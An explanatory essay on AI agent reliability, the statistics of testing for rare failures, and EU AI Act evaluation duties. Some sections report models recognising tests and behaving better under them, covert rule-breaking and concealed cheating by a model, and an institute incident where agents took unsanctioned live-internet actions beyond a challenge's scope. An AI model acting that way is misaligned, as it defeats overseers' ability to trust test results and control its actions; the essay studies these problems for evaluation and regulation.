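An average score is a poor guide to whether a model will do the same thing tomorrow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the reliability of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools. They took four properties from a survey of practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries: consistency between repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, by which they mean limits on the damage when an agent fails.

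They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. The second set is small because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

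The researchers ran each task five times. In further runs, they reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the names and formats of the data. After each agent finished, they asked it how confident it was and used a language model to judge whether it had broken any rules.

They wanted to measure consistency separately from ability. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five of its attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. With four successes out of five, *p* is 0.8 and the score drops to 0.36. An agent that succeeded exactly half the time would score 0, because its record would not help a user guess the next result.

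Rabanser and colleagues found that this kind of consistency remained low in all the models, including the newest. Agents usually took similar types of action from one run to the next, but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. The combined measure of reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose rapidly. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

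Some of this variation had causes other than deliberate randomness. Where developers allowed it, the researchers set the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. Runs can still differ at that setting because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many other requests they are processing. Adelard claims that an AI component, like any other software, consistently gives the same output for the same input. This may be true of a small model on a dedicated computer, but it is a poor guide to a frontier model serving many customers at once. By comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically.

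Most agents coped well when tools failed or data changed format, but many did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the instructions. An engineer would probably have expected the reverse, a small example of why experience with other machines does not help much in predicting how a model will fail.

The results on predictability were mixed. Recent models are better calibrated: when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't show which tasks it got wrong. On GAIA, agents have not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest models have become worse at it. Someone who checked only the low-confidence answers would still miss many of the wrong ones.

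The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and different harnesses could give different results. The overall reliability score is an unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and the researchers acknowledge that other choices would be reasonable. They also note that varied behaviour is sometimes desirable, as in creative work. The individual findings are more informative than the overall score, and the low consistency between identical runs is probably the most important for anyone writing test requirements.

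### Models that recognise tests

A thermometer behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a reactor, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. It can come to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it to, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, but Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software on purpose.

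The evidence comes partly from the intermediate steps that many recent models write out before they answer. Researchers can count how often these steps mention that the situation may be a test. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, worked with OpenAI on tests of covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against such behaviour before acting. OpenAI reported that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

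After the anti-scheming training, the models more often mentioned that they were being tested, with the rate rising from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) therefore warns that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates the results. Some of the training's apparent success may have come from models that behaved well because they had noticed the test.

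*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers edited models' reasoning to check whether recognising a test affects behaviour. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested, and fewer when they inserted them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the thoughts themselves.

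In a separate experimental run, OpenAI trained a model to become more capable, without any safety training. The rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. These rates come from particular sets of tests, so they do not show how often models recognise tests in general. They may also be too low, because a model could recognise a test without writing that it had done so.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this kind of reasoning increased during capability training in o3 and newer OpenAI models, across a variety of tasks. They add that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. In June 2026, METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol.

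Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for test requirements because they use behaviour in a test as evidence of behaviour elsewhere. If a model passes an honesty test because it recognised the test, the developer has met the requirement, but the public has learned very little about whether the model is honest in other settings. Containment requirements do not rely on inference from test behaviour, since a firewall blocks a connection whether or not the model suspects a test. Process requirements do not rely on it either, at least when they only oblige the developer to do the work and record it. If a model breaks an outcome requirement in real use, the breach counts whatever the model believed at the time.

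Standards make this worse because they have to describe their tests in enough detail for different laboratories to repeat them, and a published test is easier for a model to recognise than a secret one. Descriptions of the test may also end up in later models' training data. A standards body could keep part of the test secret, change it regularly or base it on records of real use. Each helps, but makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the test and compare results over time.

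A good test result from an AI model can be difficult to interpret. Sol cheated openly and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this. METR adds that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Under a test requirement with a pass mark, a cleaner result counts as better, but the result cannot show whether the model behaves well or has become better at recognising tests.

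### What researchers can measure today

Models' general level of capability has still followed fairly steady trends. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and described this as an on-trend improvement over an earlier model. When its measurement of Sol failed, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

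This was a reasonable judgement, somewhat like an engineer using a curve to estimate a point that nobody has measured. But the trend describes average performance on a broad set of tasks, and does not show whether a model has acquired a specific dangerous skill. It is also least useful when a new model departs sharply from it, which is the case a safety assessor would most want to catch.

Different groups can sometimes reach the same broad conclusion about a model's behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic tested several OpenAI models for misaligned behaviour and found that reasoning models such as o3 were relatively robust. OpenAI had found similar results internally. This agreement is better evidence than the developer's word alone, though it does not show that two laboratories would get the same number from the same test.

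Researchers have also begun to catalogue the ways AI models fail. In the customer service tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model, although newer models broke fewer rules overall. A company that uses such an agent would therefore know to check its refunds first.

Interpretability researchers look inside the model for patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, and sometimes alter those patterns to see whether the behaviour changes. They can explain some behaviours this way, but they cannot yet derive a frontier model's behaviour from its weights as an engineer derives a pump's flow from its dimensions. Adelard judges that current AI technologies cannot meaningfully explain why they produced a certain output. A model's written reasoning is easier to read, but it helps only as long as it reflects what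 drives the model's behaviour. METR supports OpenAI's policy of not training against this reasoning, because such training could lead models to hide their intentions.

| How well characterised | Property | What supports or limits the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Average score on a sound benchmark, with the version, harness and scoring rule fixed | Others with the same access can repeat the test |
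| Well | Broad capability compared with earlier models | Trends over several years and many benchmarks |
| Partly | The most a model can do in a given field | Success proves a capability, but failure may reflect poor elicitation |
| Partly | How often an agent breaks stated rules in a familiar kind of task | Researchers can count violations, but only in the situations they simulate |
| Partly | Whether reported confidence matches the success rate | Calibration has improved, but confidence often fails to identify the wrong answers |
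| Badly | Whether the next attempt at an open-ended task will succeed | Results vary between identical runs |
| Badly | Behaviour when the model does not suspect a test | Evaluation awareness distorts the evidence |
| Badly | Behaviour on unusual inputs, or after an update | No theory connects tested cases to untested ones |

Properties can move between these categories. Many of the earlier models in the study by Rabanser and colleagues were poorly calibrated, and the newest are noticeably better. Propensities such as honesty may be moving the other way, because testers today can be less confident than testers in 2023 that a model has not recognised the test.

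## How much can testing prove about a rare failure?

A series of good results is weak evidence against a rare failure. This limit comes from arithmetic alone, so it would remain even if an AI model never detected that it was in a test and everyone agreed on how to score each run.

If a model has probability *p* of failing on any one run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, the chance of 100 runs without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a tester who sees that result cannot rule out a 1% failure rate.

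Statisticians commonly rule out a failure rate *p* if it would produce no failures in *n* tests less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, and ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so taking logarithms of both sides gives *np* ≈ 3, or a limit of about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

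The table applies the rule to an illustrative service that handles 10 million runs a day.

| Clean runs in testing | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day that the limit still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | About 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | About 1 in 10 million | 1 |

To support a claim that a service fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a developer needs about 30,000 test runs without a failure. A service that handles 10 million runs a day could meet that limit and still fail about 1,000 times a day. To support a limit of one failure a day, the developer would need as many failure-free test runs as the service handles in three days.

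If one run fails, the tester needs about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000 to support the same claim. The same arithmetic applies to the illustrative clause about decoy computers, which allowed one attack in 1,000 runs. A model that attacked once in those runs would pass, but its true attack rate could be as high as one in 210.

Researchers who test agents usually aim for much weaker claims. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) plans a few hundred runs per condition to show that an agent causes damage less than 1% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026) needs only about 45 clean runs because it sets the limit at 5% and accepts 90% confidence.

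### What a clean benchmark is worth

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs uses this arithmetic partly to defend safety benchmarks. Kaur calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that.

A test of 520 trials is far too small for rarer harms. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. After 520 clean trials, the probability of the worse rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. Kaur compared the sizes of eight evaluation suites with the sizes they would need and found them adequate for common harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

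Improving a test can provide more evidence than lengthening it. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of attackers would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the team fails once, the probability that the model is unsafe drops from 50% to 10%. A passive benchmark comparing the two failure rates above would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to produce the same drop.

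This is a good argument for using skilled attackers, but it depends on knowing how often they succeed against both safe and unsafe models. A team that succeeds 90% of the time against every model, safe or unsafe, provides no evidence when it fails. Estimating these rates would require models already known to be unsafe in the relevant way, and for the most serious failures there may not be any. Kaur's percentages are illustrations, not measurements.

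### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before AI developers did, because some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft had to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one copy of the system.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

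They then examined several ways around the problem. One was to fix each bug found and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years.

Engineers could also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. The programmers presumably found the same parts of the problem difficult. An AI developer who multiplies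 a model's failure rate by the miss rate of the model that monitors it is also assuming independence, with little evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that even a combination of testing, redundancy and arguments from good engineering practice would often fall several orders of magnitude short of what critical applications needed.

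The standards rely on development practices instead. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels and recommends stricter practices for software with more critical jobs. In aviation, DO-178C and its predecessor DO-178B set objectives for planning, reviewing, testing and documenting software, with more objectives where a failure would be worse. An assessor can check whether a company followed these practices without waiting 340,000 years for test results.

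Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and were still dissatisfied. They had summed up DO-178B's approach as demanding a very low failure probability and then, since nobody could prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification", though they admitted that some people called this a caricature. They also found little hard evidence that the practices in IEC 61508 make software more reliable, and no agreement among its users about what failure rate a company can claim after following them.

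*Design for Validation* reports that Brian Perry of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the authority had certified the Airbus A320 even though it could not fully verify the aircraft's software. Regulators have therefore never required complex software in the most critical roles to qualify on measured outcomes alone.

Ashmore (2014), who worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more optimistic about measurement. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A standard is therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a company that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Ashmore's view is compatible with Butler and Finelli's, since they accepted that testing can establish moderate failure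 rates.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety for AI, but as a Technical Report it contains no requirements. A committee could write requirements for AI development practices in a separate document, as the aviation industry did for ordinary software. But the committee would have even less evidence about which practices work than the aviation industry had, so a developer's compliance would not justify any particular claim about the model's failure rate.

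### When 30,000 runs are worth much less

Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model cheaply and at the same time, so they can afford 30,000 runs for many tasks. But the rule of three also relies on four assumptions that can fail for AI agents: the runs are independent, test conditions resemble real use, testers recognise every failure, and the model does not change.

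Suppose a tester runs an agent 300 times on each of 100 tasks and sees no failures. If the task entirely determines whether the agent fails, those 30,000 runs provide only 100 independent observations. The upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is then about 3% of tasks rather than one in 10,000 runs.

Developers' published results are often hard to interpret for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how several developers reported zero or near-zero results. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, and gave its model 30 attempts at each. In a Gemini report, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. None of these counts can be used directly as the number of independent trials in the formula. If a developer does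 not state the number of trials or how it rounded, a reported "0%" may not even mean zero failures.

Test conditions differ from real use even when a model does not recognise the test. Users bring tasks that no tester thought of, and attackers look for inputs that make the model fail. A rate of one failure in 10,000 ordinary requests gives little protection against someone who finds a request on which the model fails half the time.

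A tester also has to notice the failures. If an automated marker catches only half of them at random, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*, but the tester can compensate with more runs. More runs reveal nothing about a kind of failure that the marker always misses, such as a subtle fault that an agent has hidden in otherwise good code. Littlewood and Strigini saw a similar problem in ordinary software. As faster computers made long simulated tests feasible, the main doubt became whether testers could trust the equipment and the judgement of what counted as a correct answer.

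The last assumption fails whenever a developer retrains the model, and may fail when the developer changes the instructions, tools or safeguards. If a tester finds a failure after 20,000 runs and the developer trains the model to avoid it, the tester has to start counting clean runs again. An agent may also change during a single long run, as its memory fills with earlier actions. Butler and Finelli noted that a failure rate that varies over time needs even more testing than a constant one.

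### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A test that records only success or failure discards information about how likely the model was to fail on each request. Suppose two models each refuse all of 1,000 harmful requests. Their results are identical, but one might have had a 10% chance of complying with the riskiest request and the other a one-in-a-million chance.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to use this missing information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the probability that each request would produce the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities the model assigned to particular words.

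They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of requests. They converted each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. For the riskiest requests, plotting this score against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high gives a roughly straight line. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate, from 1,000 requests, how risky the worst request in 100,000 would be.

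In tests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across their tests, the new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment could be high even when no single request was very risky.

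These experiments used models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations, and in most of them "harmful" meant producing one specific sentence or keyword. More seriously, the method assumes future requests will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses for a model.

They also suggest that the method could extend to billions of requests, since this would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. Butler and Finelli would probably have objected, because they warned that a model of software failures may be accurate at rates researchers can measure and wrong at much lower ones, and that no feasible experiment would reveal the error. The older paper is more convincing on this point, since the experiments here give some support to a forecast two orders of magnitude beyond the data but none to a forecast six orders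 beyond it.

Later work has made small probabilities easier to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 64%.

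Drawing ten thousand samples per request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. If the altered model was 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counted as one hundredth of a failure. With only 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

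An outside assessor could use this method only with access to the model's internals. It also measures the risk of a particular request, and Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude. They could still predict average and worst-case risk on new requests by combining estimates for many requests. But they studied single answers, and risk is much harder to estimate for an agent that takes hundreds of actions and reads unpredictable web pages.

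*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) addresses part of that harder case by giving statistical limits on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a set number of attempts. Such a limit could help with decisions about dangerous capabilities, but it would not cover harmful behavior that nobody had thought to define as a task.

### Ten runs out of 122

Testing can prove that a model can fail, since one failure is enough, but even a thousand clean runs can't rule failure out. An accident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, shows this.

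In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that in 10 of these runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It had not previously seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

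Ten out of 122 is about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 14%. This interval applies only to AISI's test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

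Even for those conditions, the interval is only a rough guide, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and reused. The 8% also mixes models that behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 |

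These problems do not affect the finding that the behaviour is possible. One well-documented run would have been enough to show that, without a representative sample or a precise rate. The investigators still had to notice the behaviour, which they did because a general security alert picked up unusual network traffic. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

A smaller test could have missed it. If each run had an independent 8% chance of containing such an action, a tester who stopped after 20 runs would have had a nearly one in five chance of seeing none. The five models with clean records averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

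## How do existing AI rules in Europe and China layer duties and guidance?

European and Chinese legislators made rules for AI models before there was an agreed way to measure what the models do. They set some duties in law and left the details to codes and standards, which experts can revise faster than a parliament can amend a law.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets its strictest model duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The experts who drafted the accompanying code assumed the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.

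### One duty, from the Act to the appendix

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware with adequate cybersecurity. All four duties are "shall" clauses in a statute, so they are legally binding.

The one-sentence evaluation duty requires providers to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. From this sentence alone, an official could check whether a provider has records of adversarial testing, but not whether it used the right protocols, because the Article doesn't name any.

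The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, which took about nine months. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models with systemic risk. Its recitals set out principles such as proportionality and precaution. Ten commitments follow, each divided into measures, and appendices add detail on subjects such as evaluation and security. The commitments and measures work as requirements for companies that sign. The chapter also has many lists of examples, which are closer to guidance.

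Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Every signatory has to analyse four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. For cyber offence, the company first writes scenarios of how an attack might happen and gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents. It uses this information to design its evaluations.

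The testers must elicit at least as much from the model as the attackers in the scenarios could. They must test it with tools like those customers will use, and check whether the safeguards hold when someone tries to break them. Independent outsiders must also run evaluations, unless the model is no riskier than an accepted earlier one or the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The company then reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

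| Level | What the text asks for | What an official could check |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Evaluation with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, and documented adversarial testing | Whether records of adversarial testing exist |
| Commitment 3 | An analysis of each systemic risk that the provider has identified | Whether each risk on the list has an analysis |
| Measure 3.2 | Evaluations that are at least state of the art, use appropriate methods and include open-ended testing | Whether open-ended testing took place |
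| Appendix 3 | Valid and reproducible results, strong elicitation, qualified staff and outside evaluators | Staff records, the evaluators' access to the model, and whether a repeat gives a similar result |
| Measure 7.3 | A report with all relevant results, the methods and scoring, and at least five random samples from each evaluation | Whether the report contains these items |

The clauses become easier to check further down the table. For example, the rule about matching customers' tools would bar a company from testing a model with a poor harness if it sold the model with a much better one, and an official could check this by comparing the two harnesses. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra showed how much a score can depend on the harness.

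But most of the numbers in Appendix 3 are only examples. The appendix describes 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, and lists a PhD or three years of relevant work among the indicative qualifications for evaluators. An official who finds that a team had only ten days has reason to ask questions, but the shorter time is not automatically a breach.

The five random samples are a firm minimum that anyone can count, but they are less useful for finding problems. If a model cheated in 5% of its runs, five random samples would include a case of cheating only about 23% of the time. The AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. It can ask for more than five, so the five samples are best understood as a first look.

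### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

"Appropriate" is one of two expressions that appear throughout the chapter and determine how demanding it is. The glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. To apply this definition, an official must already know which measures work.

The glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as best. There are only 5 to 15 providers, so the supervised companies would have a lot of influence over the baseline.

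An official could still identify an obvious breach. If a company gave its model one attempt at each hacking task, and published research showed that 30 attempts revealed far more, the company's elicitation would clearly not be state of the art. Confirming that a company had met the standard would be much harder. Two competent officials could disagree about a borderline case, and the chapter contains no test to settle it.

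Neither expression would satisfy the ISO/IEC rule that a requirement must be objectively verifiable, but the drafters had good reasons for using them. A code that named SWE-bench Verified in July 2025 would have relied on a benchmark whose flaws OpenAI published seven months later. The recitals also invite companies to develop new methods, and a fixed list of tests would discourage that.

Vague words work in British nuclear regulation because operators need a licence from the regulator that interprets those words. The AI Office is in a weaker position because it does not license models. A signatory has to give the office its report by the time the model goes on the market, but does not have to wait for approval. If the office considers the evaluations inadequate, it will often have to object to a model that people already use.

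### What a signatory has to produce

A company that signs the chapter must give the AI Office three main kinds of document. The first is a framework that explains how the company manages systemic risk in general. It must state when the company will run extra tests, who is responsible for each risk, and which safeguards each level of risk would require. It must also estimate when the company's models will reach the next level of risk. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model and send the office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

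The levels of risk, or "tiers", must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model can currently do. For example, a company might say that a model reaches a tier when it completes half of a named set of hacking tasks, and an official could then check whether it had. However, the company chooses the tasks and the threshold, and only has to justify them. It may also describe its estimate of a risk with a word, such as "moderate".

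A company must also add a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that attackers might defeat. The chapter says only that the margin should be appropriate and gives no size, which is understandable because nobody has reliable data on how far current tests understate the danger. But a company could add a very small margin and still claim to comply.

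The second document is a report on each model. It sets out why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It must also specify how the company intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse to help with. The company must include the system prompt too, which is the instructions the model receives before a user's first message.

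A written specification partly fills the gap Adelard described, where nobody has defined the correct behaviour. If a model helps with something on its list of refusals, a tester can call that a failure without arguing about what the company wanted. But the chapter does not say how often a model must follow its specification.

A company normally has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier reasoning, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. Nuclear engineers have a similar rule for changes to an approved configuration. The AI rule depends on the company recognising that a change matters, which is difficult when retraining can affect behaviour on any input.

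Reports on serious incidents are the third kind of document, and they have the most precise deadlines:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

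The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The time runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, or has good reason to suspect it. An official can easily compare two dates, but may have to read internal messages to establish the first one. A company with poor monitoring effectively has more time because it learns of incidents later.

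Some of the most checkable clauses are about security. Signatories must keep a register of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's parameters, require multi-factor authentication, and review access at least every six months. If they encrypt stored parameters, they must use at least 256-bit security. These are containment requirements, but a company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

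Under the chapter, a company has to resist outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, without any existing access to the company. The company could test this by hiring such a team to attack it. If the team failed, this would be decent evidence that the company meets the requirement, although a different team might have succeeded.

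At the other extreme, signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture". The chapter suggests signs of one, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. This clause has the same strengths and weaknesses as the nuclear clauses on safety culture.

### What a company gains by signing

The duties in Article 55 are binding, and the Code is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with them. A provider that doesn't rely on the Code can show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta has the same Article 55 duties as the others for any model with systemic risk, but it has to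 show compliance without relying on the Code.

The Act uses "shall" for providers' duties, while the Code uses "will" for signatories' commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) paraphrases many of the Code's measures with "shall", which makes them look like statutory duties. A company that never signed the Code does not breach it by ignoring a measure, but it might still breach Article 55 of the Act if it has done nothing equivalent.

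Signing also does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. The objectives in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* state that adherence does not constitute "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory that follows every measure can cite the Code in its defence, but the AI Office can still conclude that the company's evaluations fall short of Article 55.

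A company can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act until there is a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited. Following a harmonised standard would put the company in a stronger position because it brings a presumption of conformity.

European standards committees have been working mainly on a different part of the Act. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, last updated 2025) explains that the first batch of requested standards covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The committees missed their original deadline of April 2025. The Commission may request standards for other parts of the Act but has no deadline for doing so.

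Pouget and colleagues also doubt that the standards will contain many numerical limits. In food safety, experts can set a maximum concentration of lead because they have long experience with the product and a laboratory test for lead. AI is too varied and too new for similar limits, so the standards will probably describe processes that need expert judgement. This prediction is about high-risk systems, which usually have one stated purpose, but it seems at least as likely to hold for general-purpose models.

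If they are right, a harmonised standard for frontier models might have much the same content as the Code but a different legal effect, because meeting even a vague clause would help a company earn a presumption of conformity. A company could claim the presumption after a weak evaluation if nobody could prove that the evaluation was below the state of the art. The case for precise clauses is therefore stronger in a harmonised standard than in the Code.

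The Code already contains a small version of this mechanism. Its measure on responsibilities is "presumed to be fulfilled" if a company adopts a listed structure appropriate to its risks. For example, a board committee must oversee systemic risk, and the executive who monitors the risk must not also run research or product development. An official can check most of this from an organisation chart. The Code could include this presumption because corporate governance is well understood, but it has none for evaluations.

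### The first months of enforcement

For the first year, companies had these duties but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

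The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and says that the office may use its formal powers if the discussions are not sufficient. When the duties are vague, the office and a company can use these discussions to work out what a state-of-the-art evaluation means for a particular model. But outsiders cannot see what they agreed, and two companies might receive different answers.

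The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests.

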